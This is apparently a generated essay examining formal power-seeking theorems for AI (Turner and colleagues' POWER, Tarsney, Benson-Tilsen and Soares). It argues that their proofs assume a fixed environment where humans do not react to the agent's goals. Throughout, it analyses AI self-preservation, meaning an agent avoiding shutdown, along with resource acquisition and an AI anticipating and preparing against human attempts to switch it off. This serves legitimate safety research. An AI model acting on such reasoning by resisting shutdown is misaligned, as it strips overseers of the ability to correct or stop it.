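# The fixed-environment assumption in formal power-seeking theorems for AI

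## Decision problems with one agent and with several

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing, roughly, that for most goals an ideal decision-maker might have, the best plan keeps its options open. Such a plan avoids shutdown and leads to positions from which the agent can still do many things. The theorems interest people who worry about advanced AI because they suggest that a machine could seek power over humans even if nobody gave it a desire for power. The proofs concern a single agent in an environment whose rules stay the same whatever the agent plans, and any humans in that environment are part of the rules. Real humans, however, respond to a machine by bargaining with it, testing it, or refusing to plug it in. The proofs therefore do not settle whether an AI that gains from keeping its options open when nobody responds would still gain when people do.

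Individual decision theory assumes that everything outside the agent follows fixed probabilities, while game theory includes other agents with their own goals. A very short argument for the value of having options holds in decision theory but can fail in game theory, and the simplest cases of both theories show exactly where it fails.

### One agent and an environment

AI researchers usually describe a single decision-maker in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop, in which an agent acts on an external environment, receives an observation, and acts again, aiming to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. In the simplest version, called a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees everything relevant about its situation.

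Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines an MDP by six components: a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a finite set of actions, a reward for each move, a discount factor, a distribution over starting states, and the transition probabilities. The transition probabilities matter most for power-seeking. They give the chance T(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. This chance depends only on s and a, not on the agent's history, its goals, or its plans for other states. The fixed-environment assumption is that the world works this way too.

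A slippery corridor of three cells, left, middle and right, illustrates the definition. In each cell the agent can try to step left or right. A step works with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the right cell, which it never leaves, and no other rewards. The discount factor is 0.9, so a reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, a reward two steps later by 0.81, and so on. Discounting makes the agent prefer earlier rewards, and it also keeps the total finite when a process runs forever.

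A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in every state. Take the policy "always step right" and ask what it is worth from the middle cell. With probability 0.8 the agent collects its reward at once. With probability 0.2 it slips and faces the same problem again, one step later. Writing V(M) for the value of the middle cell,

V(M) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(M),

which gives V(M) = 0.8 / 0.82, or about 0.976. From the left-hand cell the agent must first reach the middle, so

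V(L) = 0.8 × 0.9 × V(M) + 0.2 × 0.9 × V(L),

and V(L) comes to about 0.857. There are four policies that differ in the two cells where the choice matters, and from the left-hand cell the other three never earn anything. The optimal value of a state is the value of the best policy from there, V\*(s) = max V^π(s), with the maximum running over all policies π. Here it is 0.857 on the left and 0.976 in the middle.

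Two properties of this calculation hold in every MDP. First, the agent can choose its action in the left-hand cell knowing only the value of the middle cell, without reconsidering what it will do there. Second, it never needs to choose at random, because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, at least one optimal policy is always deterministic. Both properties can fail when there is a second decision-maker.

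### Why a larger menu cannot hurt a lone agent

Each policy, followed from a given state, produces a stream of outcomes with definite probabilities. Call each such stream an option, and call the whole set of options open to the agent its menu. Now compare two menus, A and B, where B contains everything in A and perhaps something more. Let u(x) be what option x is worth to the agent, and let a be the best option in A. Since a is also in B, the best option in B is worth at least u(a). Therefore

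max over B of u(x) ≥ max over A of u(x).

The proof is simply that an agent with the larger menu can ignore the added options and do whatever it could do with the smaller one.

In the corridor, adding an action can leave a cell's value unchanged or raise it. Suppose the agent has a third action in the middle cell, which is not in the original example, a jump towards the right-hand cell that works with probability 0.5. Stepping is better, so the agent never jumps, and the middle cell is still worth 0.976. If the jump works with probability 0.95, the agent uses it. The middle cell's value then rises to about 0.995, which raises the left-hand cell's value to about 0.873, although nothing has changed on the left. Adding the jump cannot lower either value, whatever its success rate.

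Chance makes no difference to the argument, because an option with uncertain results still has a single expected value. The same reasoning applies to decision trees, which Tarsney (2025) uses instead of MDPs in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. In a decision tree, an agent moves through a finite series of choices and chance events to a final outcome. The value of a position is the expected utility of the best lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the agent can reach from it, and extra branches can only add lotteries. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, apply the reasoning to resources. In their model, an agent's resources determine which actions it can take, so more resources give it more freedom of action and are, in their words, "never detrimental".

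The argument rests on two premises. The first is that the agent picks the best option on its menu. This holds for an ideal agent, which loses nothing by deliberating over a long menu and never gives in to a temptation it would have preferred not to face. The second is that an option is worth exactly as much on the long menu as on the short one. This premise is easier to miss because the proof uses u(a) for the value of option a without specifying which menu a is on. In an MDP, theSecond premise holds automatically, because the transition probabilities from a state under an action don't depend on which other actions the agent has.

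The result shows that a larger menu is never worse, but not how often it is better, which depends on what the agent wants. To address this, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, average the optimal value over many possible goals, with some adjustments, and call the average POWER.

### When somebody else is choosing too

In its simplest form, a game has a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A player's strategy is a complete plan of what to do, which may include randomising. "Strategy" is the game theorist's word for a policy. One of the small games Garrido-Merchán uses is the stag hunt, in which two hunters separately decide whether to hunt a stag, which they can only catch together, or a hare, which either can catch alone. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and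 the second is Column's.

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

The value of hunting stag to Row can't be determined without an assumption about what Column will do. If Column's choice is fixed at stag, Row gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better. If Column's choice is fixed at hare, Row gets 1 from stag and 3 from hare, so hare is better. Each of these is a best response, the choice that serves a player best given what the others do. If Row is unsure and thinks Column will hunt stag with probability p, stag has an expected value of 4p + (1 − p) and hare is worth 3 regardless, so stag is better only when p is above two-thirds.

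A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Both hunters going for the stag is one equilibrium, and both going for hares is another, even though both players prefer the first. In a third, each hunts stag with probability two-thirds, and both are indifferent between stag and hare. The definition determines which combinations are stable, but not which one the players will end up in.

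Not every game has this much interdependence. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players can cooperate or defect, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Either player could work that out by solving two small single-agent problems, one for each choice the other might make. Both then defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating. At the other extreme is matching pennies, in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and in the only equilibrium both players choose heads or tails with equal probability, whereas a lone agent never needs to randomise. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

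With only one player, this theory reduces to the earlier one. A best response is then just a best choice, because there is nobody else to respond to, and Garrido-Merchán proves that the equilibria of a one-player sequential game of this kind are exactly the optimal policies of an MDP. Defenders of the lone-agent argument therefore cannot object that game theory uses a different standard of rationality. Players still maximise their payoffs, but when there are several players, each one's payoff also depends on what the others choose.

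That choice may depend on what you are able to do. In the stag hunt, Column acts on a guess about what Row will do, and a sensible guess starts from the options Row has. Suppose Row has sold the hare snares and Column knows it. Row can then only hunt stag, so Column's best response is to hunt stag too, and Column doesn't need to estimate p. The change in Row's options changes Column's behaviour before Row makes any move in the hunt.

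Go back to the proof with this in mind. Write r(A) for what the other side does when it knows that the agent holds menu A, and r(B) for what it does when the agent holds the larger menu B. The comparison is now between

max over A of u(x, r(A)) and max over B of u(x, r(B)).

The best option in A, a, is still available in B, but its value is now u(a, r(B)) rather than u(a, r(A)). If the two responses differ, the new value may be lower. The proof works when r(A) and r(B) are the same, as they will be if the other side cannot see or guess what is on the menu, or does not care. Otherwise the proof fails at this step, and in some games the agent is worse off with the larger menu.

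### The instrumental convergence thesis, and why people wanted a proof

The claim that AI systems would seek options and resources predates any theorem about it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007; published in a conference volume in February 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would share certain drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't play while it is off. Omohundro (2009) added in *AGI-08 Talk* that the robot would also have a reason to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, since these help with almost any goal.

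The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and form. His instrumental convergence thesis, stated in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that there are several things whose "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources as candidates. He credits Omohundro as the pioneer but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He points out that people have no drive to file tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent goal among modern humans.

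Much of this is the larger-menu argument applied to all goals at once. A machine that is running and well supplied has many options, and for most purposes at least one of them will be better than the only option it has when switched off. Tarsney lists keeping one's options open among the proposed convergent goals, and observes that most of the others could count as forms of power.

Theorems are needed partly because the informal argument persuaded some people completely and others not at all. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the chess robot example, while members of his lecture audiences stood up, red in the face, to dispute it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who described the earlier arguments as "purely philosophical", cite critics who expected intelligent systems to become ethical through trade and cooperation,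 or to leave humanity alone because resources are abundant. Turner and colleagues faced a different objection, that the whole worry comes from reading human ambition into machines that need not have any. A proof that power-seeking follows from the structure of the decision problem, without any assumptions about human psychology, would answer that objection.

Another, better reason to use a formal model is that the phrase "a wide range of final goals" is vague. The chess robot example cannot make it precise, because one can always name a goal that favours the opposite behaviour. For example, a machine whose only goal is to be off will try to switch itself off. Saying that most goals favour staying on requires a model that specifies the goals and a way of counting them.

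Formal results depend on the assumptions of their models. Benson-Tilsen and Soares claim to have vindicated Omohundro and Bostrom "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Nine years later, Tarsney finds that there is still no satisfactory general formalisation, because the existing theorems assume particular kinds of goals (typically a discounted sum of rewards) and decision situations.

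The informal versions also contained warnings about other agents. In his talk, Omohundro allowed an exception to the rule that an AI will protect its goals. In a conflict, an agent might deter its opponent by adding a desire for retribution to its own goals and letting the opponent see the change. Bostrom notes in a footnote that information never has negative value in the usual formal models, but that these models assume agents who "are not transparent to other agents". He also says that where a superintelligence may face other superintelligences, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. He does not extend this caveat to humans. The first two exceptions require a second party who can inspect the agent's internals and act on what they find, but the MDP in which Turner and colleagues proved their theorems has only one decision-maker.

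## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they hold fixed

Turner and colleagues begin with a rewardless MDP, a world with no goal in it. They then hold this world fixed, apply many different reward functions to it, and ask what the optimal policies have in common. Any people in the world therefore react the same way to a given action in a given state, whatever the agent's goal.

### Options as visit counts

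To compare goals, one needs a description of the agent's options that doesn't mention any goal. The theorems use visit distributions. A visit distribution lists how often the agent can expect to be in each state, with later visits counting for less. A policy π, starting from state s, produces

f(π, s) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γᵗ × E[e(sₜ)],

where γ is the discount factor, sₜ is the state at time t, and e(sₜ) is a column of numbers with a 1 in the place for that state and 0 everywhere else.

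In the slippery corridor, an agent that always steps right starts in the middle cell, and each step from there leaves it in place with probability 0.2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, its expected discounted visits to the middle cell are 1 + 0.18 + 0.18² + …, or about 1.22. The right-hand cell gets about 8.78. The counts always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, so a different policy can only shift visits from one state to another.

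In this model a reward belongs to a state, and the agent collects it on every visit. The value of a policy is then the number of visits to each state times the reward there, added up, or f · r for short. The policy and the transition probabilities determine f, and the goal determines r. Let F(s) be the set of all visit distributions that the agent can produce from s by following one policy or another. The optimal value of s is

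V\*(s) = max over f in F(s) of f · r.

F(s) is the set of options available to the agent at s, and a goal only determines which of them is best. Some options are never the single best under any goal. For example, if the agent can stay permanently in either of two states, alternating between them is never better than staying in the better one. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and can leave them out of their theorems.

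### Computing POWER

Two corrections turn a state's average optimal value into its POWER. The first removes the reward for the starting state, since the agent has no control over being there already. The second is a factor of (1 − γ)/γ, which stops the figure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

Suppose that from s the agent can move in one step to any of n states, where it then stays permanently. With γ at 0.9, picking state i means one visit to s and nine discounted visits to i. POWER leaves out the reward from the visit to s and multiplies the rest by 1/9, which gives the reward at i. The agent picks the state with the largest reward, so POWER is the average value of the largest of n rewards. The same cancellation works for any discount factor.

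If each reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the largest reward averages n/(n + 1). POWER is therefore 1/2 with one lasting outcome, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three. A machine that someone has permanently switched off has only one lasting outcome, but its POWER isn't zero because the reward for that outcome still averages 1/2.

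In the paper's main example, one state lets the agent stay put or visit a neighbouring state where it can't remain. The first state's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. This is higher than the POWER of a dead end and lower than that of a state with a free choice between two lasting outcomes.

For a patient agent, nearly all differences in POWER come from steps it cannot undo. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01. Permanent shutdown is the obvious example of an irreversible step, which is why so much of the discussion concerns it.

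POWER assumes optimal play, which can overstate an agent's power. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy chooses the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they replace the optimal policy with the policy the agent would actually produce for each goal. Their example has five lasting outcomes, two of which require finding one particular action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. With uniformly distributed rewards, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. This rises to 3/4 when it can find the three easy outcomes, and to 5/6 with full knowledge. This version relaxes the assumption of a perfect agent but still holds the transition probabilities fixed.

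### What "most goals" means

POWER depends on which goals are averaged. If the only goal is to be switched off, the off state has the most POWER. To avoid choosing a convenient distribution of goals, Turner and colleagues count permutations. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by reassigning its rewards among the states. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made by permuting the states in the same way.

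The comparison works like a vote within each orbit. One state has at least as much POWER as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give it more POWER than the other as give it less. Members that give both states equal POWER don't count. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split passes. But the condition has to hold in every orbit, so it doesn't matter which reward function one starts from.

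An example that is not from the paper shows the count. A machine can let itself be switched off, or it can stay on and then settle in either a red room or a blue room. All three outcomes last forever, and the machine maximizes its long-run average reward. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three outcomes.

| Reward for off | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Best choice | Best choice after swapping the off and red rewards |
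|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | off | on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | off | on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | on | off |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | on | off |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | on | on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | on | on |

Staying on is best in four of the six permutations, and being off is best in the other two. With k rooms and rewards that are all different, being off is best in only 1 of every k + 1 permutations.

### The permutation argument and the theorems

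The last column of the table shows the proof on a small scale. Whenever off is the best choice, swapping its reward with the red room's makes staying on the best choice. So each of the two goals that favour being off has a partner that favours staying on, and two more goals favour staying on with or without the swap.

The general version compares two menus of options, A and B, where B contains a copy of A, meaning that some swap φ of states turns every option in A into an option in B. The swap exchanges states in pairs and leaves the others unchanged, so applying it twice restores the original arrangement. A(r) is the best value on menu A under rewards r, and φr is the rewards after the swap.

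If one relabels the options and the rewards together, the values stay the same, so A(r) is also the best value of the relabelled options under φr. Those options are all in B, which may contain others as well. Hence A(r) ≤ B(φr), and by the same reasoning A(φr) ≤ B(r). Suppose some goal r favours the smaller menu, so that B(r) < A(r). Then

A(φr) ≤ B(r) < A(r) ≤ B(φr),

and the swapped goal favours the larger menu. Every goal that favours A has a partner that favours B, and no two goals share a partner, so A can never win the vote. The only substantial step is that B's extra options can't lower its best value, which is the larger-menu argument for a lone agent.

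Proposition 6.6 applies this to POWER. If F(s) contains a copy of the undominated options in F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions of goals, at every discount factor. If s also has an undominated option outside that copy, the reverse claim is false.

Proposition 6.9 compares actions rather than states. Suppose the options following action a contain a copy of those following action a′. Then a leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided that the agent can't return to where it started after taking a′. Action a is also at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided that the agent has no other way to reach the states that the two actions lead to. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Immediately breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so optimal policies tend to avoid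 doing so.

The proposition has to treat POWER and optimality separately because an action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment in the appendix, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. Going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals.

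Exact copies are hard to find in realistic environments, and irregular chance events make them even harder to find. Theorem 6.13 partly avoids this problem by considering only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Their average reward depends only on the share of time they end up spending in each state. If one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither set shares states with the agent's remaining worthwhile patterns, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to contain the optimal pattern.

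Corollary 6.14 covers shutdown. If there are at least two states in which the agent could stay forever, then for most distributions, the optimal policy is at least as likely to end up somewhere else as in any given one of them. If there are at least three, the reverse claim fails. The corollary applies only to where the agent settles, so a robot may well cross the centre of a room, although it probably won't stay there. But an agent can't leave a permanent off state, so avoiding it as a final destination means never entering it. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where the ghosts that kill the player are part of the fixed dynamics.

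The corollary is exact only for an agent that doesn't discount the future. POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that strictly gains POWER for such an agent also gains it for sufficiently patient agents. Turner and colleagues leave the matching result for optimal actions to future work.

### Where the proofs need a fixed environment

In the chain of inequalities, A(r) and A(φr) are the best values on the same menu under two different goals. The menu is the same because the transition probabilities determine F(s), and the fixed-environment assumption makes those probabilities the same for every policy and every reward function. Turner and colleagues describe this method when they discuss Pac-Man: "Fixing the dynamics, as the reward function varies". If people respond to the agent's goal, swapping the rewards also changes the menus, and the two outer inequalities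 are no longer justified.

Suppose that people can read the goal of the machine with the two rooms, and will switch it off whatever it chooses, unless being off already has the highest reward. In the four rows where a room has the highest reward, both choices now end in shutdown, so the machine is indifferent. In the other two rows, it still prefers to be off. The machine used to prefer staying on in four of the six rows, and now it doesn't prefer staying on in any of them.

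Each row of the revised example is still a valid MDP, and one can compute an optimal policy for it as usual, but the six rows no longer share a single MDP. The theorems compare goals within one environment, so showing that each goal has an environment of its own is not enough to apply them.

A subtler problem arises when the environment responds to the agent's policy. The formula for optimal value still works, because one can compute a visit distribution for each policy and take the maximum over all policies. But suppose two policies both send the machine to the red room, and only one of them would make it resist if somebody came to switch it off. If nobody ever comes, an MDP gives both policies the same visit distribution, because they differ only in a state the machine never reaches. People who inspect the machine beforehand, however, may let it through if it has the compliant policy and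 stop it if it has the other. The map of states and actions then no longer determines which options the machine has, and the theorems depend on that map to establish which menu contains a copy of which.

These assumptions limit what the theorems imply for people who share a world with the agent, though they are not errors in the mathematics. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies of very patient agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others. Earlier studies that they cite used a different measure of control, based on information theory, and found that agents behaved like adversaries when they minimised a human's control and were helpful when they maximised it. Neither finding shows that an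 agent raising its own POWER would lower anyone else's.

The paper also warns that most real tasks hide some information from the agent, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner went much further in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicting that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He answered the suggestion that people could just turn off a misbehaving AI by arguing that an AI smarter than any human would foresee the attempt and prepare for it. That may be so, but in this reply the AI anticipates the humans while they don't anticipate its preparations. The theorems can't support that asymmetry, because only the agent in an MDP anticipates anything. Elsewhere in the dissertation,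 Turner does treat the human as a second player, in a game where the human tells the AI its true objective only after a delay.

### The same assumption in other theorems

The theorem of Benson-Tilsen and Soares uses a different setting, which Tarsney describes as an environment of separate regions among which the agent allocates its resources. The model specifies how each region changes and how resources spent at one step generate resources for the next. It could represent a rival who wanted the same region only through these rules, so the rival's behaviour would be fixed before the agent chose anything.

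*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) says that most later results build on the model of Turner and colleagues, including the theorems of Turner and Tadepalli (2022) and of Krakovna and Kramar (2023). Such extensions can relax the model's assumptions about the agent while keeping its assumption about the world. Turner summarises one that drops the requirement of optimality. It covers "parametrically retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that a change in parameters can redirect from one outcome to another, and he observes that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable. The work also puts a lower bound on the strength of the tendency, showing that a larger proportion of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as more power comes to be at stake. This is more informative than a claim about "most" settings, which could mean a bare majority or nearly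 all of them. The extension doesn't add anyone who responds to the decision-maker.

Tarsney makes much weaker assumptions about goals. His agent has a random utility function over final outcomes. Permuting the outcomes must not change the probabilities, no region of possible utility functions may have zero probability, and the agent must almost surely care about something. He shows that if one choice leaves available all the lotteries that another does, and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. If the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set rather than the smaller set itself, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, again by the larger-menu argument.

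Many choices don't fit any of these patterns. Suppose there are three outcomes, and one branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The other branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other two equally prefers the first branch, where its chance of getting an outcome it likes is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 3/5 rather than 1/2. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will do, although he thinks the prospect of near-absolute power would tempt most of them.

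His decision trees assume a fixed environment in two ways. Each branch at a chance event has a "predetermined" probability, and the agent ranks the positions ahead of it without regard to the alternatives or to what it did earlier. If other people are watching, an alternative that the agent turned down may affect how they treat it later. His argument for survival also depends on this assumption. A living agent could, with some idealisation, obtain the one lottery available to a dead agent by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. But people may react to an idle machine that is still running in ways they would not react to one switched off for good.

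Tarsney's pizza example shows how one person's power can depend on other people. A group of friends are ordering together, and each is so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone proposed. By his definition, each friend has absolute power over the order, given how the others are actually disposed to behave. He uses the example to show that one agent's power needn't come at another's expense, though he suggests that it partly must among people who want different things and won't give way. The example also depends on holding the friends' dispositions fixed. If they became less meek once one of them began to insist, that friend's power would disappear when they tried to use it.

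### Objections that leave the environment alone

The best-known criticisms of these theorems concern goals and behaviour. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that pursuing it would be rational. He writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but that he isn't likely to try to become one because it would take too much time and might well fail. He rejects the reply that such drawbacks are smaller for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and the argument was supposed to work without knowledge of the agent's desires.

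Gallow's own approach is to give an imaginary superintelligence random desires, specify a decision with n options, and ask whether any option has a better than 1/n chance of being the rational one. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. The difference between having power and pursuing it matters most for Proposition 6.6, which concerns only how useful it is to be in a state. Proposition 6.9 and Theorem 6.13 concern what is optimal to do, so they already account for the downsides of pursuing power, at least those included in the MDP.

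Thorstad asks how the theorems are supposed to show a risk of catastrophe. An argument for catastrophic risk needs the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue some goal so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. An agent can find something useful without pursuing it that far. Thorstad has uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other things. He argues that the theorems mostly support a later step in the argument, that an AI already pursuing such a goal would resist shutdown. This is a fair description of what they prove. Turner and colleagues offered the step from avoiding shutdown to taking resources from others only as a conjecture.

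Thorstad's second objection is about how to count states. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in forever but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem most goals favour going in. Accepting that result would mean there is an easy way to make AI safe. One could reply that a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but that gives up the method of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. Which option most goals favour therefore depends on how finely the modeller divides up the states, and nothing in the theorems determines that.

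Thorstad also doubts that permutations reveal much about motivation. An agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to anything else will choose shutdown, and the fact that most permutations of its rewards would favour something else doesn't bear directly on that choice. Turner and colleagues had partly conceded this in a footnote, accepting that designers may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others. They add that even designers who try to specify a good reward function may struggle to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

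None of these criticisms settles whether an agent would have the menus in the theorems among people who respond to it. Dreamland does alter the transition probabilities, but the designer alters them once, before the agent chooses, and they are the same for every goal. Gallow likewise specifies in advance what each act would bring about and how likely the agent thinks each possible world is. He comes closest to the issue when he notes in passing that a larger menu takes longer to think through, and that having a larger menu than other people may cause resentment and competition. He adds that it isn't irrational to count that as a drawback.

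## How other people are written into the environment

When other people act in the agent's world, the next state depends on their actions as well as the agent's. Game theorists model this as a stochastic game, in which every player acts in each state and the transition probabilities depend on all the actions together. If everyone except the agent behaves in a fixed way, one line of algebra turns the stochastic game into an MDP.

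### The folding formula

Suppose that the agent takes action a in state s while a human takes action b, and that the next state is then s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, b). Suppose also that in state s the human takes action b with probability h(b | s). Averaging over the human's possible actions gives

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b h(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b).

The new probabilities T′ depend only on the state and the agent's own action, so they define an ordinary MDP. If rewards depend on b, one averages them the same way.

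For example, a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 90% of pushes when nobody is leaning on the other side and never opens when somebody is. If somebody is leaning on it 30% of the time, the door opens with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0, or 0.63. The MDP represents this door in the same way as an unattended door that is stiff enough to open on only 63% of pushes.

This step loses no accuracy. Garrido-Merchán proves that the optimal policy of the folded MDP is exactly a best response to the human's behaviour in the original game. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove a matching result and describe the folded-in players as "stationary noise". Folding in is also routine in policy-space response oracles, a family of training methods that build up a stock of strategies by repeatedly computing best responses. According to *Sample-Efficient Policy Space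 Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026), these methods fix the opponents' strategies, absorb them into the environment, and solve the resulting MDP. A power-seeking theorem applied to a folded MDP is therefore about best responses to people whose behaviour is already fixed.

Writing the human into the environment as h(b | s) requires the human's behaviour to depend only on the current state. It can't depend on how the agent reached that state or change over repeated visits. It also can't depend on the agent's policy, meaning what the agent would do in other states, because the policy is not an input to h.

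### Folded-in people can still react

The theorems allow for human resistance, because the agent's actions change the state and h can prescribe different behaviour in every state. A human folded into the MDP can run towards a fire that the agent started, or lock a room after the agent leaves it. The human can also respond within a single step, after seeing the agent's action. In that case h(b | s, a) replaces h(b | s), and T′ still depends only on s and a.

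In the Pac-Man example of Turner and colleagues, the ghosts' reactions are part of the environment. The example keeps the video game's dynamics, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze, but leaves out its usual scoring. In the position discussed, a player who goes left is killed, and the game then stays forever on a "game over" screen showing the final configuration. A player who goes any other way can reach thousands of different long-run patterns. Corollary 6.14 therefore implies that policies maximising average reward tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the Pac-Man score.

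In the Pac-Man example, the ghosts are other agents that respond constantly to the player. They fit into an MDP because the positions of the player and the ghosts are part of the state. Their behaviour also determines how many options each move leaves open. If the ghosts kept their distance, going left would no more end the game than going right would. In this model, the ghosts can't treat a player differently for having a different reward function or for planning a different move three corridors away.

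### A guard at the door

An invented example shows how a human reaction affects POWER. An agent at a junction can enter the near wing of a building, which has two rooms, or try to enter the far wing, which has three. It can stay forever in whichever room it picks. A guard watches the far wing, and if the agent tries to enter, the guard permanently shuts it down with probability q.

With the uniform rewards used earlier, the near wing has a POWER of 2/3, the far wing 3/4, and the off state 1/2. Turner and colleagues define the more power-seeking of two actions as the one that leads to more POWER on average. Settling gives 2/3 for certain. Trying gives

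(1 − q) × 3/4 + q × 1/2 = 3/4 − q/4,

which is greater than 2/3 only if q is below 1/3. With a guard who intervenes one time in ten, trying for the far wing seeks more power, at 0.725. With a guard who intervenes half the time it comes to 0.625, and settling is the power-seeking action. The guard reacts to what the agent does and is still part of an ordinary MDP.

The theorems remain true in this MDP, but they no longer apply to the choice. Without the guard, the far wing's three rooms contain a copy of the near wing's two, so, by the permutation argument, trying is at least as good for most goals. With the guard, for any q strictly between 0 and 1, every option on the far side is a gamble between a room and being off. Relabelling states can't turn a certainty into a gamble, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

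Comparing the two actions across two orbits of goals shows that the conclusion fails as well as the proof. There are six lasting outcomes: the five rooms and being off. The first orbit contains the six goals that assign 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. For an agent that maximises its average reward, settling is better under the two goals that reward a near room. Trying is better under the three that reward a far room and the one that rewards being off, since the guard may switch the agent off. Trying is therefore better for four goals and settling for two. The second orbit contains the six goals that assign 0 to a single outcome and 1 to the rest. If the 0 is assigned to a room, the two actions are equally good. If it is assigned to being off, settling is better, so settling is better for one goal and trying for none. A claim about "most" goals has to hold in every orbit, so neither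 action is favoured for most goals, however rarely the guard intervenes.

People are an obvious source of the irregular chance events that make exact copies hard to find, because they guard some things more closely than others. If the guard stopped the agent with the same probability in both wings, the gambles would match and the far wing would again contain a copy of the near one. If the guard always stopped the agent in the far wing (q = 1), that side would have only one outcome, and the theorem would favour settling. To apply the theorems, one must count the options left after people have reacted, not just the three rooms on one side of the floor plan and the two on the other.

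### People who remember

Many people treat a machine according to what it did in the past, so their behaviour depends on more than the current state. The standard fix is to include the relevant history in the state.

Tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the simplest case. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) classifies it as stationary because its rule depends on past actions and not on time. Including a tit-for-tat player in the environment requires a state that records the agent's last move. The resulting MDP has two states, one in which the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect.

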